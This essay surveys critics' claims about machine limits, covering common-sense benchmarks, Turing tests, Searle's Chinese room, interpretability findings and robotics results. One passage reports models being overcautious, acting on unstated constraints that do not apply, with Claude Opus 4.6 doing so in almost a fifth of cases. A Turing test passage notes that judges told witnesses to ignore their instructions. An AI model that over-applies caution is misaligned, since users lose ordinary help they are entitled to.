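A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the car into account, since it might choose driving regardless. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair, an unstated fact rules out the tempting choice, and a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, makes that choice correct in the other version. A model with common sense should change its answer between the two. Trained raters judged every question first, and the team kept only pairs on which the raters mostly agreed.

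| | Took the hidden fact into account when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden fact, but it was overcautious in almost a fifth of the cases with no hidden fact. Nine of the ten models were worse than the human raters at telling the two kinds of case apart, and the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was very slightly better. The raters' scores are somewhat inflated, however, because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep.

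Questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 answered them correctly only 47 percent of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models answered "drive" 46 percent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose weights are public. A person who remembers the car would say "drive" at any distance, but six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car shifted them towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance, which was too little to outweigh their tendency to recommend walking when the car wash was close.

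Language models avoid part of Dreyfus's dilemma because they don't check facts one at a time. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word however many facts might be relevant, and training has already adjusted how much each consideration counts. But the model can still give a decisive fact too little weight, so it takes the second of Dreyfus's options, leaving things out and sometimes failing.

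Models that fail common-sense questions usually already have the unstated fact they need. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took information from a prompt that stated this fact outright and copied it into the internal activity of Qwen3-14B. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, a simple detector could find the fact in the model's internal activity with 88 percent accuracy, but copying in the information hardly changed the answer.

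Changing the prompt can help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question rose from 0 to 85 percent when instructions made it describe the situation and the task before choosing. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same technique achieved only between 0 and 30 percent inside a 60-line set of instructions like those companies use in products. On Li and colleagues' pairs, most prompt changes made no measurable difference, and some just made models more cautious about everything.

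Somewhat newer models still fail on related trick questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that suggest a calculation, such as a plan that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 refused and gave the right reason 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-5.5. Some models identified the problem but helped anyway. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed on, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

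Neither Wu's team nor Li's tested Claude Fable 5.1, so their results can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still make the mistake. Repeating the original question wouldn't show this either, because the question is now famous and its answer is probably in newer models' training data.

The claim that digital computers can't answer common-sense questions at all has been disproved, although nobody did so by listing facts and rules. The claim that machines can't use common sense as reliably as a sensible adult still holds, but barely. The best models match average people on SimpleBench, and one matched trained raters on Li and colleagues' pairs. But as of mid-2026, leading models still missed some requirements that almost any attentive adult would notice, and applied others where they weren't needed. A model that matched careful people on newly written pairs, including ones like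 the car wash, would disprove this claim too.

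## Conversation and understanding of language

Critics have made two different claims about machines and conversation: that a machine could not talk as people do, and that it would not understand what it said, however well it talked. Performance tests can settle the first claim, but the second is about meaning. Several critics made both together, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

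### Blocks on a table

Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, which gave the Winograd schemas their name, describes SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands, questioned any that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had moved.

SHRDLU combined grammar with facts about the table. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or it should go onto a block that is already in the box. The program could check its facts for a blue pyramid on a block and drop the first reading if it found none. It then turned the remaining reading into a series of moves, clearing away any blocks that were in the way.

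Lighthill admired the thesis, but noted in his volume with colleagues that a large computer had been only just sufficient for slow conversation about a tabletop. Extending the methods to a much wider subject, he wrote, "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". For example, a sentence's possible structures multiply as phrases like "in the box" are added. "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope" ends with two such phrases and has five possible structures, while a sentence with four has 42. A program that chose between structures as SHRDLU did would have to check each one against everything it knew.

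This claim about method was right. Nobody extended SHRDLU to ordinary conversation. Winograd himself gave up on the approach, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book that used Heidegger's philosophy to criticise it. The programs that now converse about almost anything learned to do so from text.

### What the waitress wore

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, tried to give programs everyday knowledge in larger pieces. His *scripts* listed what usually happens in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Given a story stating only that John ordered lobster, paid and left, a program with this script can answer that he ate the lobster.

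In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus listed questions that he thought such a program could not answer. Was the waitress wearing clothes when she came to the table? Did she walk forwards or backwards? Did the customer eat with his mouth or his ear? If the program couldn't answer these, he thought, its correct answers to other questions had been tricks or lucky guesses. A programmer could add these facts to the script, but someone could always think of another question.

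Dreyfus was right about scripts. Language models easily answer all three questions, and many others that nobody prepared them for, so the questions no longer separate people from machines. But Dreyfus said only that a program that failed the questions had not understood the story, so he isn't committed to saying that a program that answers them has understood it.

### Turing tests since 2025

In the usual version of Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. Turing also forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, but that date was more than twenty years too early. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the test's pass mark.

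In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen. Some language models had only a brief instruction to convince the judge they were human. Others also had the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules.

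| Machine | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. ELIZA's low score shows that most judges were paying attention, though some chose it because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

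One could object that the persona is just a trick, since someone who types four words at a time gives a judge little to go on. Jones and Bergen answer that judges always compared the model with a real person, so it had to seem more human than that person, not just plausible. That is a good answer as far as the test goes, but the judges did not make the test very demanding. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Their verdicts were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Turing had foreseen a version of this problem and suggested that a machine would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy didn't give it away. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a statistical model could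 predict judges' choices from differences in linguistic features, whether people competed with GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to make imitation harder. The final verdicts were right in 47 percent of games, wrong in 44 percent and undecided in the rest. With only 36 games, the true share of correct verdicts could easily be as low as a third or as high as three-fifths. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions in which all the participants judged one another. The judges still sometimes mistook models for people.

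*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. The paper concludes that claims of a pass are premature. But it tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen found that the same model can pass or fail depending on its instructions. A failure by one model with one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about what models can do.

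Machines have disproved Descartes's claim that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people say to it, as well as the claim that no machine could pass for a person in a short conversation. A long interview by experts is a harder test. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with each candidate. The bet still has a few years to run.

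### Adding three and five

Some recent critics made much more specific claims about language models. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguished *form*, the marks or sounds of a language, from *meaning*, the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the text contains only form.

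Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with GPT-2, a model from 2019. When they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model that had learned only from text. OpenAI had already published a counterexample by the time they presented their paper at a conference in July 2020. GPT-3, published that May, had learned only by predicting text, and after seeing a few worked examples in its input it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right.

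In another example, someone with only a few sticks asks for help against an angry bear. GPT-2 suggested punching the bear and running to the store. Current models give sensible advice, but this doesn't strictly refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers also train these models on people's ratings of their answers and often on images. Bender and Koller had allowed that such training might teach a model some meaning.

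Bender and Koller also imagined a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and then had to predict what a program would print. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar task with 800 short Python functions. When it reasoned step by step, it predicted the output correctly 81 percent of the time. However, GPT-4's training text contained many examples of what code does when run, and nobody has tested the model that Bender and Koller described. They wanted to show what the training data lacked, and they knew the condition was artificial, calling their own test "ridiculous". But that condition makes their argument less relevant to real models, whose training text was never so limited.

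### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a bolder prediction in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). He said that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object will obviously move too. He continued: "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He thought that even a "GPT 5000", however powerful, was "never going to learn about this".

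GPT-4 answered LeCun's question correctly in 2023. It can also take images as input, but models trained only on text, such as DeepSeek-R1, get it right too. By then the example was famous, so similar questions are better evidence. In one question from *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), someone drops an ice cube into a glass of water, puts the glass in a box, carries the box to the living room, pours the water onto the floor and takes the box and glass to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the ice cube was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted in twenty minutes.

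LeCun may have been right that no text explained what happens to an object on a pushed table, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what some text explains. Models can learn from stories about drinks on trays and luggage on trolleys that things move with whatever is carrying them, just as they learn which things fit inside others.

He has since relied more on a broader argument about quantity, which Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. That text would take someone 400,000 years to read. This is a reasonable argument that children get much more from sight than models get from text, but it doesn't show that text leaves out anything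 in particular. One moment's view of a room is also nearly the same as the next, and children born blind still learn what happens to a cup on a tray.

### Languages that no one could speak

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They were referring to *impossible languages*, which have rules that no human language has. Grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases. No known language forms the negative by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence, although this would be a simple rule for a computer. Chomsky thinks children are born with expectations that exclude such rules, and that language models lack these expectations. Andrea Moro and colleagues made the claim testable by writing that models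 "learn impossible grammars just as well as human grammars", a passage quoted in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024).

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission* (2024). They made impossible versions of English by shuffling or reversing words, or by placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. They trained a separate small GPT-2-type model on each version and measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for each word. The models trained on real English reached lower perplexity in fewer training steps, which counts against Moro's wording.

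The difference is less impressive if the impossible languages were harder for another reason. Randomly shuffled words are hard for any learner because they have less of a pattern. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection and concludes from a review of the literature that models often learn real languages and many impossible ones equally well. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended Kallini's method to more languages and more kinds of change. Models again learned the impossible versions about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports new experiments that found a difference.

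The claim is wrong if it covers every impossible language, but the evidence so far mostly supports a narrower version, that models don't share people's particular expectations about grammar. This difference matters to linguists who want to use language models to explain how children learn to talk. It doesn't limit what models can do, since being able to learn backwards Finnish doesn't stop a model from learning Finnish. The newspaper article did suggest one mistake that programs might make in practice, which was to take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Current models correctly explain that other people can't reason with him.

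### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is only about understanding. His immediate target was Schank's story programs. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send back, identifying them only by shape. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running that program.

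In later work, Searle set the argument out in steps:

1. A program is purely formal, in that it handles symbols by their shape and not by what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is *about* a hamburger.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The room is there to support the third step, where most of the disagreement lies.

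According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders say that memorising the rules would create a second system inside the man, and that he might not share its understanding, just as he is unaware of how his own brain handles grammar. Searle found this absurd, but that does not show it is false.

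Intuition is also a poor guide to what a process this large would or would not understand. GPT-3 does roughly two calculations with each of its 175 billion weights for every word it produces. A man doing one calculation a second, without sleep, would need about 11,000 years per word.

The *robot reply* is that symbols alone are not enough and should be connected to the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would have a regular connection to hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. The man would handle those by their shape too, without knowing that some came from a camera or that others moved an arm. He added that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that running the right program is not enough by itself.

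Searle accepted that machines can think. He considered the brain a machine, and allowed that people might build another one with the same power to produce understanding. He denied only that a program could supply that power.

Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so no conversation could refute him, even if a model fooled every judge for a year. For the same reason, a model's mistakes don't support him. His claim is not a prediction about what computers will be able to do.

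### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller tell a similar story with a different conclusion. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can't build one, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send, and A takes this as a sensible reply. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

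Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that the lack of meaning will eventually show. They argue that people constantly say new things, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". If that is the only way to continue a conversation without understanding it, the success of language models is evidence that they have learned more than pairs of messages.

But Bender and Koller don't always accept success as evidence of understanding. They discuss programs that learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they write, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who argues this way about every task is making Searle's claim instead of theirs, and gives up the prediction about the bear.

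### What researchers find inside

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the model's next move was legal up to 99.99 percent of the time. When the team retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, it still scored 99.98 percent, so it can't have been looking up memorised sequences. Li's team also found that a detector could read the state of each square from the model's activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

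Larger models represent some features of the real world in a similar way. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple detector could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activity as it read their names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes related results. In models that had read only text, the relations between colour words matched those between colours as people see them. Given a few examples of words like "left" and "north" in a grid, GPT-3 could use other direction words correctly, even when researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled it.

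The evidence that models represent truth is weaker. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a detector reading a model's activity could tell true statements from false ones with 71 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such detectors often failed on simple negated sentences. The detectors may therefore pick up something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds.

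These experiments count against the view that language models store only which words go together. At least some models build an internal description of a situation and use it, though not reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Other models could correctly define a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it, which a person who knew the definition would be unlikely to do. These are older models, but their failures show that a correct explanation from a model is weaker evidence of ability than the same explanation from a person.

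It is harder to say whether an internal map of places is *about* those places. A critic can point out that the map might fit some other set of objects arranged in the same way, and that nothing in the model links it to the real ones. A defender can answer that the people who wrote the text provide the link, since they wrote "Paris is south of London" because it is. Most people who have never been to Paris also rely on other people's words and maps to know where it is.

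Searle would accept all of these findings and say the map is just more symbols. One could make the same objection about a brain, where a researcher finds cells firing but no meanings. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that programs lack them. But he never specified what those powers were, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

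## Physical skill

Searle thought that connecting a computer to cameras and arms would not help it understand anything. Dreyfus thought a body mattered a great deal, both to what a machine could do and to what it understood. In September 1967 he argued in the *Review of Metaphysics* that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body, and that no programmer could reproduce the body's contribution on a digital computer.

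### Why a body was supposed to matter

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus describes someone who reaches for a glass of water and picks up milk by mistake. The first sip tastes like neither water nor milk. The person can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only once they think of milk. Dreyfus thought that in perception generally, a vague expectation of the whole gives the details their meaning. He traced this expectation to the body's readiness to act. He thought a computer, by contrast, has to start from definite details and build up to the whole.

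Dreyfus made a similar argument about movement. People reach for an ear and a nearby spot on the back in completely different ways, without working out a path for either. A programmer has to calculate the path, and each extra joint makes the calculation longer. Minsky had built an arm with six degrees of freedom by 1965, but Dreyfus had heard a rumour that nobody had yet got it to move at all. In a game like table tennis, the computer would also have to finish calculating before the ball arrived, so he thought the outlook was "not very promising".

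Papert replied that engineers can work out whether a particular arm can intercept a ball, and that existential philosophers have nothing to add. How it feels to play table tennis might interest a neurologist, but it doesn't show what a machine can do. He was right that this was an engineering question, but too optimistic in calling it "routine", since robots took almost sixty years to reach professional standard.

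Dreyfus also described how people might learn a skill without using any physics. Someone waves an arm, happens to touch something, finds that this satisfies a need, and follows the principle "Do that again." This is close to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Dreyfus offered his account as an alternative to what computers do, but reinforcement learning runs well on digital computers, and the best table tennis robot learned to play this way.

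Lighthill was equally pessimistic about robots. In a volume written with colleagues, he compared the hand-eye coordination that researchers were struggling to build with what an octopus can learn. He reported that some able researchers now saw "negligible hope of approaching human levels of achievement". His televised case the next year, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, concerned a harder goal than matching people at one physical task, because a robot could do that and still be useless at every other.

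Lighthill contrasted these robots with an automatic landing system for aircraft, which used conventional engineering and landed more reliably than pilots. McCarthy pointed out that this system had radio signals to guide it and a runway that was guaranteed to be clear. He thought that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI, and that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was even harder. Robots still do much better when someone has arranged their surroundings.

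### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*. Others had noticed it earlier. Dreyfus found it ironic in 1972 that computers did best at the "higher" abilities once thought uniquely human. Even Simon expected machines to have a flexible nervous system long before they had flexible senses, hands or legs.

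Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. This explains well why people underestimate physical skills, which feel effortless, but it is a poor predictor of what will be hard for machines. Vision is far older than language, yet neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation.

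Other explanations concern how machines learn. The internet holds enormous amounts of text but very few records of the forces and joint movements involved in washing a pan. Physical mistakes also cause damage, such as broken plates, so a robot can't learn from millions of failures the way a chess program can. Finally, people rely on touch, and most robot hands can feel very little. These explanations lead to different predictions. If data is the main problem, robots should do well wherever a simulator can supply practice, even in very fast sports.

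### Table tennis

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind's robot won 45 percent of its matches against players of different standards, which made it a decent amateur. Sony's robot, Ace, then improved from beating some strong players to beating most of the professionals it faced.

| Robot and date | Opponents | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | Beginners | All |
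| DeepMind, 2024 | Intermediate players | 55% |
| DeepMind, 2024 | Advanced players | None |
| Ace, April 2025 | Five elite players | 3 of 5 |
| Ace, April 2025 | Two professionals | 0 of 2 |
| Ace, spring 2026 | Nine professionals | 8 of 9 |

The elite players had each played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). In 2026, Ace beat professionals including Miyuu Kihara, whom Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists as 26th in the world, and Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) quotes Hirano's estimate that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

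A fast table tennis ball travels at over 20 metres a second and often takes less than a quarter of a second to arrive. Nine cameras around the court track its position and three more measure its spin. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* gives this system's delay as 10.2 milliseconds, in which the ball moves about 20 centimetres. A neural network then adjusts the racket's path up to a thousand times a second. Ace has eight degrees of freedom, two more than the arm in Dreyfus's rumour.

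The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used it on the real robot without further training. This worked because the simulator was very accurate. Mukai and colleagues wanted it to predict the racket's position to within 4 millimetres, and its average error was about half a millimetre. Ace also coped with some situations that are hard to simulate, such as balls that clip the net. Heavy spin was more difficult, though AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that in the 2025 matches Ace returned more than 75 percent of balls at spins of up to about 72 turns a second.

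Ace does not have to navigate, and its cameras are not on its body. It serves with one hand, under an exception the rules make for disabled players, and never changes ends. The claim about hand-eye coordination no longer holds for table tennis, and these concessions do little to change that. They matter more to anyone who wants a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar room and play.

Humanoid robots are getting closer to human skill at table tennis. In August 2026, one rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing without a remote operator. It saw the ball only through ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A team leader told the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that Ding was in effect feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026). But the makers had started the project only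 in April, and by August two of the robots could keep up a rally of 77 shots. The same article describes a humanoid from Hong Kong that played outdoors using its own sensors.

### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. A left turn across oncoming traffic involved so many factors, they wrote, that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Their doubt was reasonable. In March 2004, the American military's research agency held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one got a little over seven miles.

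The geometry of the turn is simple. If an oncoming car is travelling at 20 metres a second and the turn takes five seconds, the car has to be more than 100 metres away. The hard part is predicting what everyone will do. The oncoming driver may speed up, or a cyclist hidden behind a van may ride out. Modern driverless cars use neural networks, trained on records of real traffic, to predict several possible paths for each road user. The car then chooses a manoeuvre that is safe given the likely paths, and recalculates many times a second. Nobody discovered a full set of rules for this, so Levy and Murnane's sentence has held up as a claim about method. But many people took it to mean that computers would not drive, and they now do.

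Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes in the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where left turns happen, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but these are rare enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 percent.

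Waymo's own staff did this analysis, though they published it in a peer-reviewed journal and used crash reports that companies must file by law. The analysis can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had fewer than two in 127 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

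Driving is also the best evidence that the consequences of errors hold robots back. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while its passengers worked the pedals. Companies then needed about 25 years to handle the remaining 2 percent well enough to remove the driver, and they still don't handle all of it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Early in 2026 Waymo still operated only in selected areas of certain cities and had little experience of carrying passengers in snow. No driverless car had shown that it could drive in an unfamiliar country, as a person who learned in Phoenix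 can do in a rental car in Oslo.

### Homes and factories

A general-purpose robot would have to do many jobs in places nobody had prepared for it. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so that it learns to predict the next movement from camera images.

Robots trained this way can do short tasks in unfamiliar homes fairly reliably. In 2024 Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained models for five tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bag, using about a thousand demonstrations of each. In new homes with new objects, the robots succeeded about 90 percent of the time when they could check their work and retry. But housework consists of many such steps, and at that rate a robot would complete ten in a row only 35 percent of the time.

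Long household chores are still difficult for robots. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a simulated home, and the winning program scored 26 percent even with credit for partly finished work. Physical Intelligence, an American company, did better in real homes. In April 2025 its model π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it still made mistakes. It had practised in about 100 other homes. Its performance improved as the number of training homes grew, and eventually came close to that of a model trained in the test homes. This supports the explanation that robots have been held back by a shortage of training data.

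The evidence about touch is mixed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies training robots on video are leaving out touch, the sense human hands depend on most. People with numbed fingertips do take several times as long to light a match. But in November 2025 a newer Physical Intelligence model, relying mainly on cameras, made espresso for most of a day and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for two hours. Many household tasks evidently don't need a fine sense of touch, though threading a needle or finding keys in a bag might.

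Factories are easier because the work repeats. The company Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about eleven months. The robots had to place each part in a fixture to within 5 millimetres. This was useful work, but it was one job at one station, and industrial robots have done similar jobs for decades.

Videos of robots doing chores are poor evidence of the robots' own skill unless the maker says whether a person was controlling them. At a Tesla event in October 2024, staff operated the humanoids remotely for much of their conversation with guests. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot NEO a year later, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter saw it do chores only under remote control, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to have staff guide the robot through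 chores it had not learned. Since a person can do chores through the robot's cameras and hands, its body is capable of the work, and the main thing missing is the ability to control itself.

The general-purpose robot therefore still hasn't been built, and Lighthill was right about it for far longer than he was about speech or handwriting. But most of these results are at least a year old, and robots can improve quickly. Ace lost to both its professional opponents, then beat eight of nine about a year later, so figures from 2025 are a weak guide to what robots will fail at next.

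### Whether thinking needs a body

Dreyfus suspected that abstract thought depends on bodily skill. If he meant that each thinker needs its own body, he was wrong. Language models with no body have proved famous theorems, and they answer most everyday questions about objects and places.

Dreyfus's defenders can say that people with hands and eyes wrote the text and filmed the videos these models were trained on, so a model may have learned from them what they learned by touching things. The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar argument long before language models. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of a later edition of Dreyfus's book, Collins (1996) accepted much of the book. He agreed that a language depends on the bodies of the people who share it, but argued that someone with very limited physical abilities can still learn it by talking with them. His example was Madeleine, a patient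 of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands but had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could feel hurt. A language model has no body at all, so its success favours Collins.

Experiments suggest that robots can learn some things from text, images and videos of people. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on internet images and text and trained it further on robot recordings. It succeeded 62 percent of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model without the internet training. It could follow instructions about objects that were not in the robot recordings, but it learned no new movements from the internet. More recent work suggests that this limit is not fixed. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported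 that models already trained on many kinds of robot data could also learn from videos of people, which nearly doubled their scores in situations that only the videos had shown.

The weaker claim, that intelligence needs bodily experience from some source, is hard to test because nobody has a large collection of text written by authors without bodies. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games, but neither game requires knowledge of physical sensations, such as the taste of milk. Even if the claim is true, it does not support Dreyfus's conclusion about computers, because models have learned from ordinary writing and video a good deal of what people learn through their bodies.

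## How many of the claims held

The critics discussed so far were right about as often as they were wrong. In the table below, the verdict shows whether AI gained the ability, and the last column shows whether the claim was right as stated. For example, computers did eventually beat David Levy at chess, but not within the ten years his bet covered.

Each lag is the number of years from the critic's statement to the first machine that clearly did what the critic had ruled out, by any method. Some of these dates are judgement calls. The lag for hard proofs is 61 years, ending in 2026, but it would be 31 years if the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture counted.

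| Claimant and year | What machines could not do | Kind | Verdict | Years until it fell | Critic right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, 1637 | Answer whatever people say | In-principle | Fallen | 388 | No |
| Lovelace, 1842 | Originate anything (the Analytical Engine) | State report | Fallen | 154 | Yes |
| Jefferson, 1949 | Write a sonnet from felt emotion | Meaning | Untestable | – | – |
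| Selfridge and Neisser, 1960 | Recognise patterns without being limited by hand-made features | Method | Fallen | 29 | Yes |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Choose the right meaning of "pen" | In-principle | Fallen | 63 | No |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translate well in the foreseeable future | Dated | Fallen | 65 | Yes |
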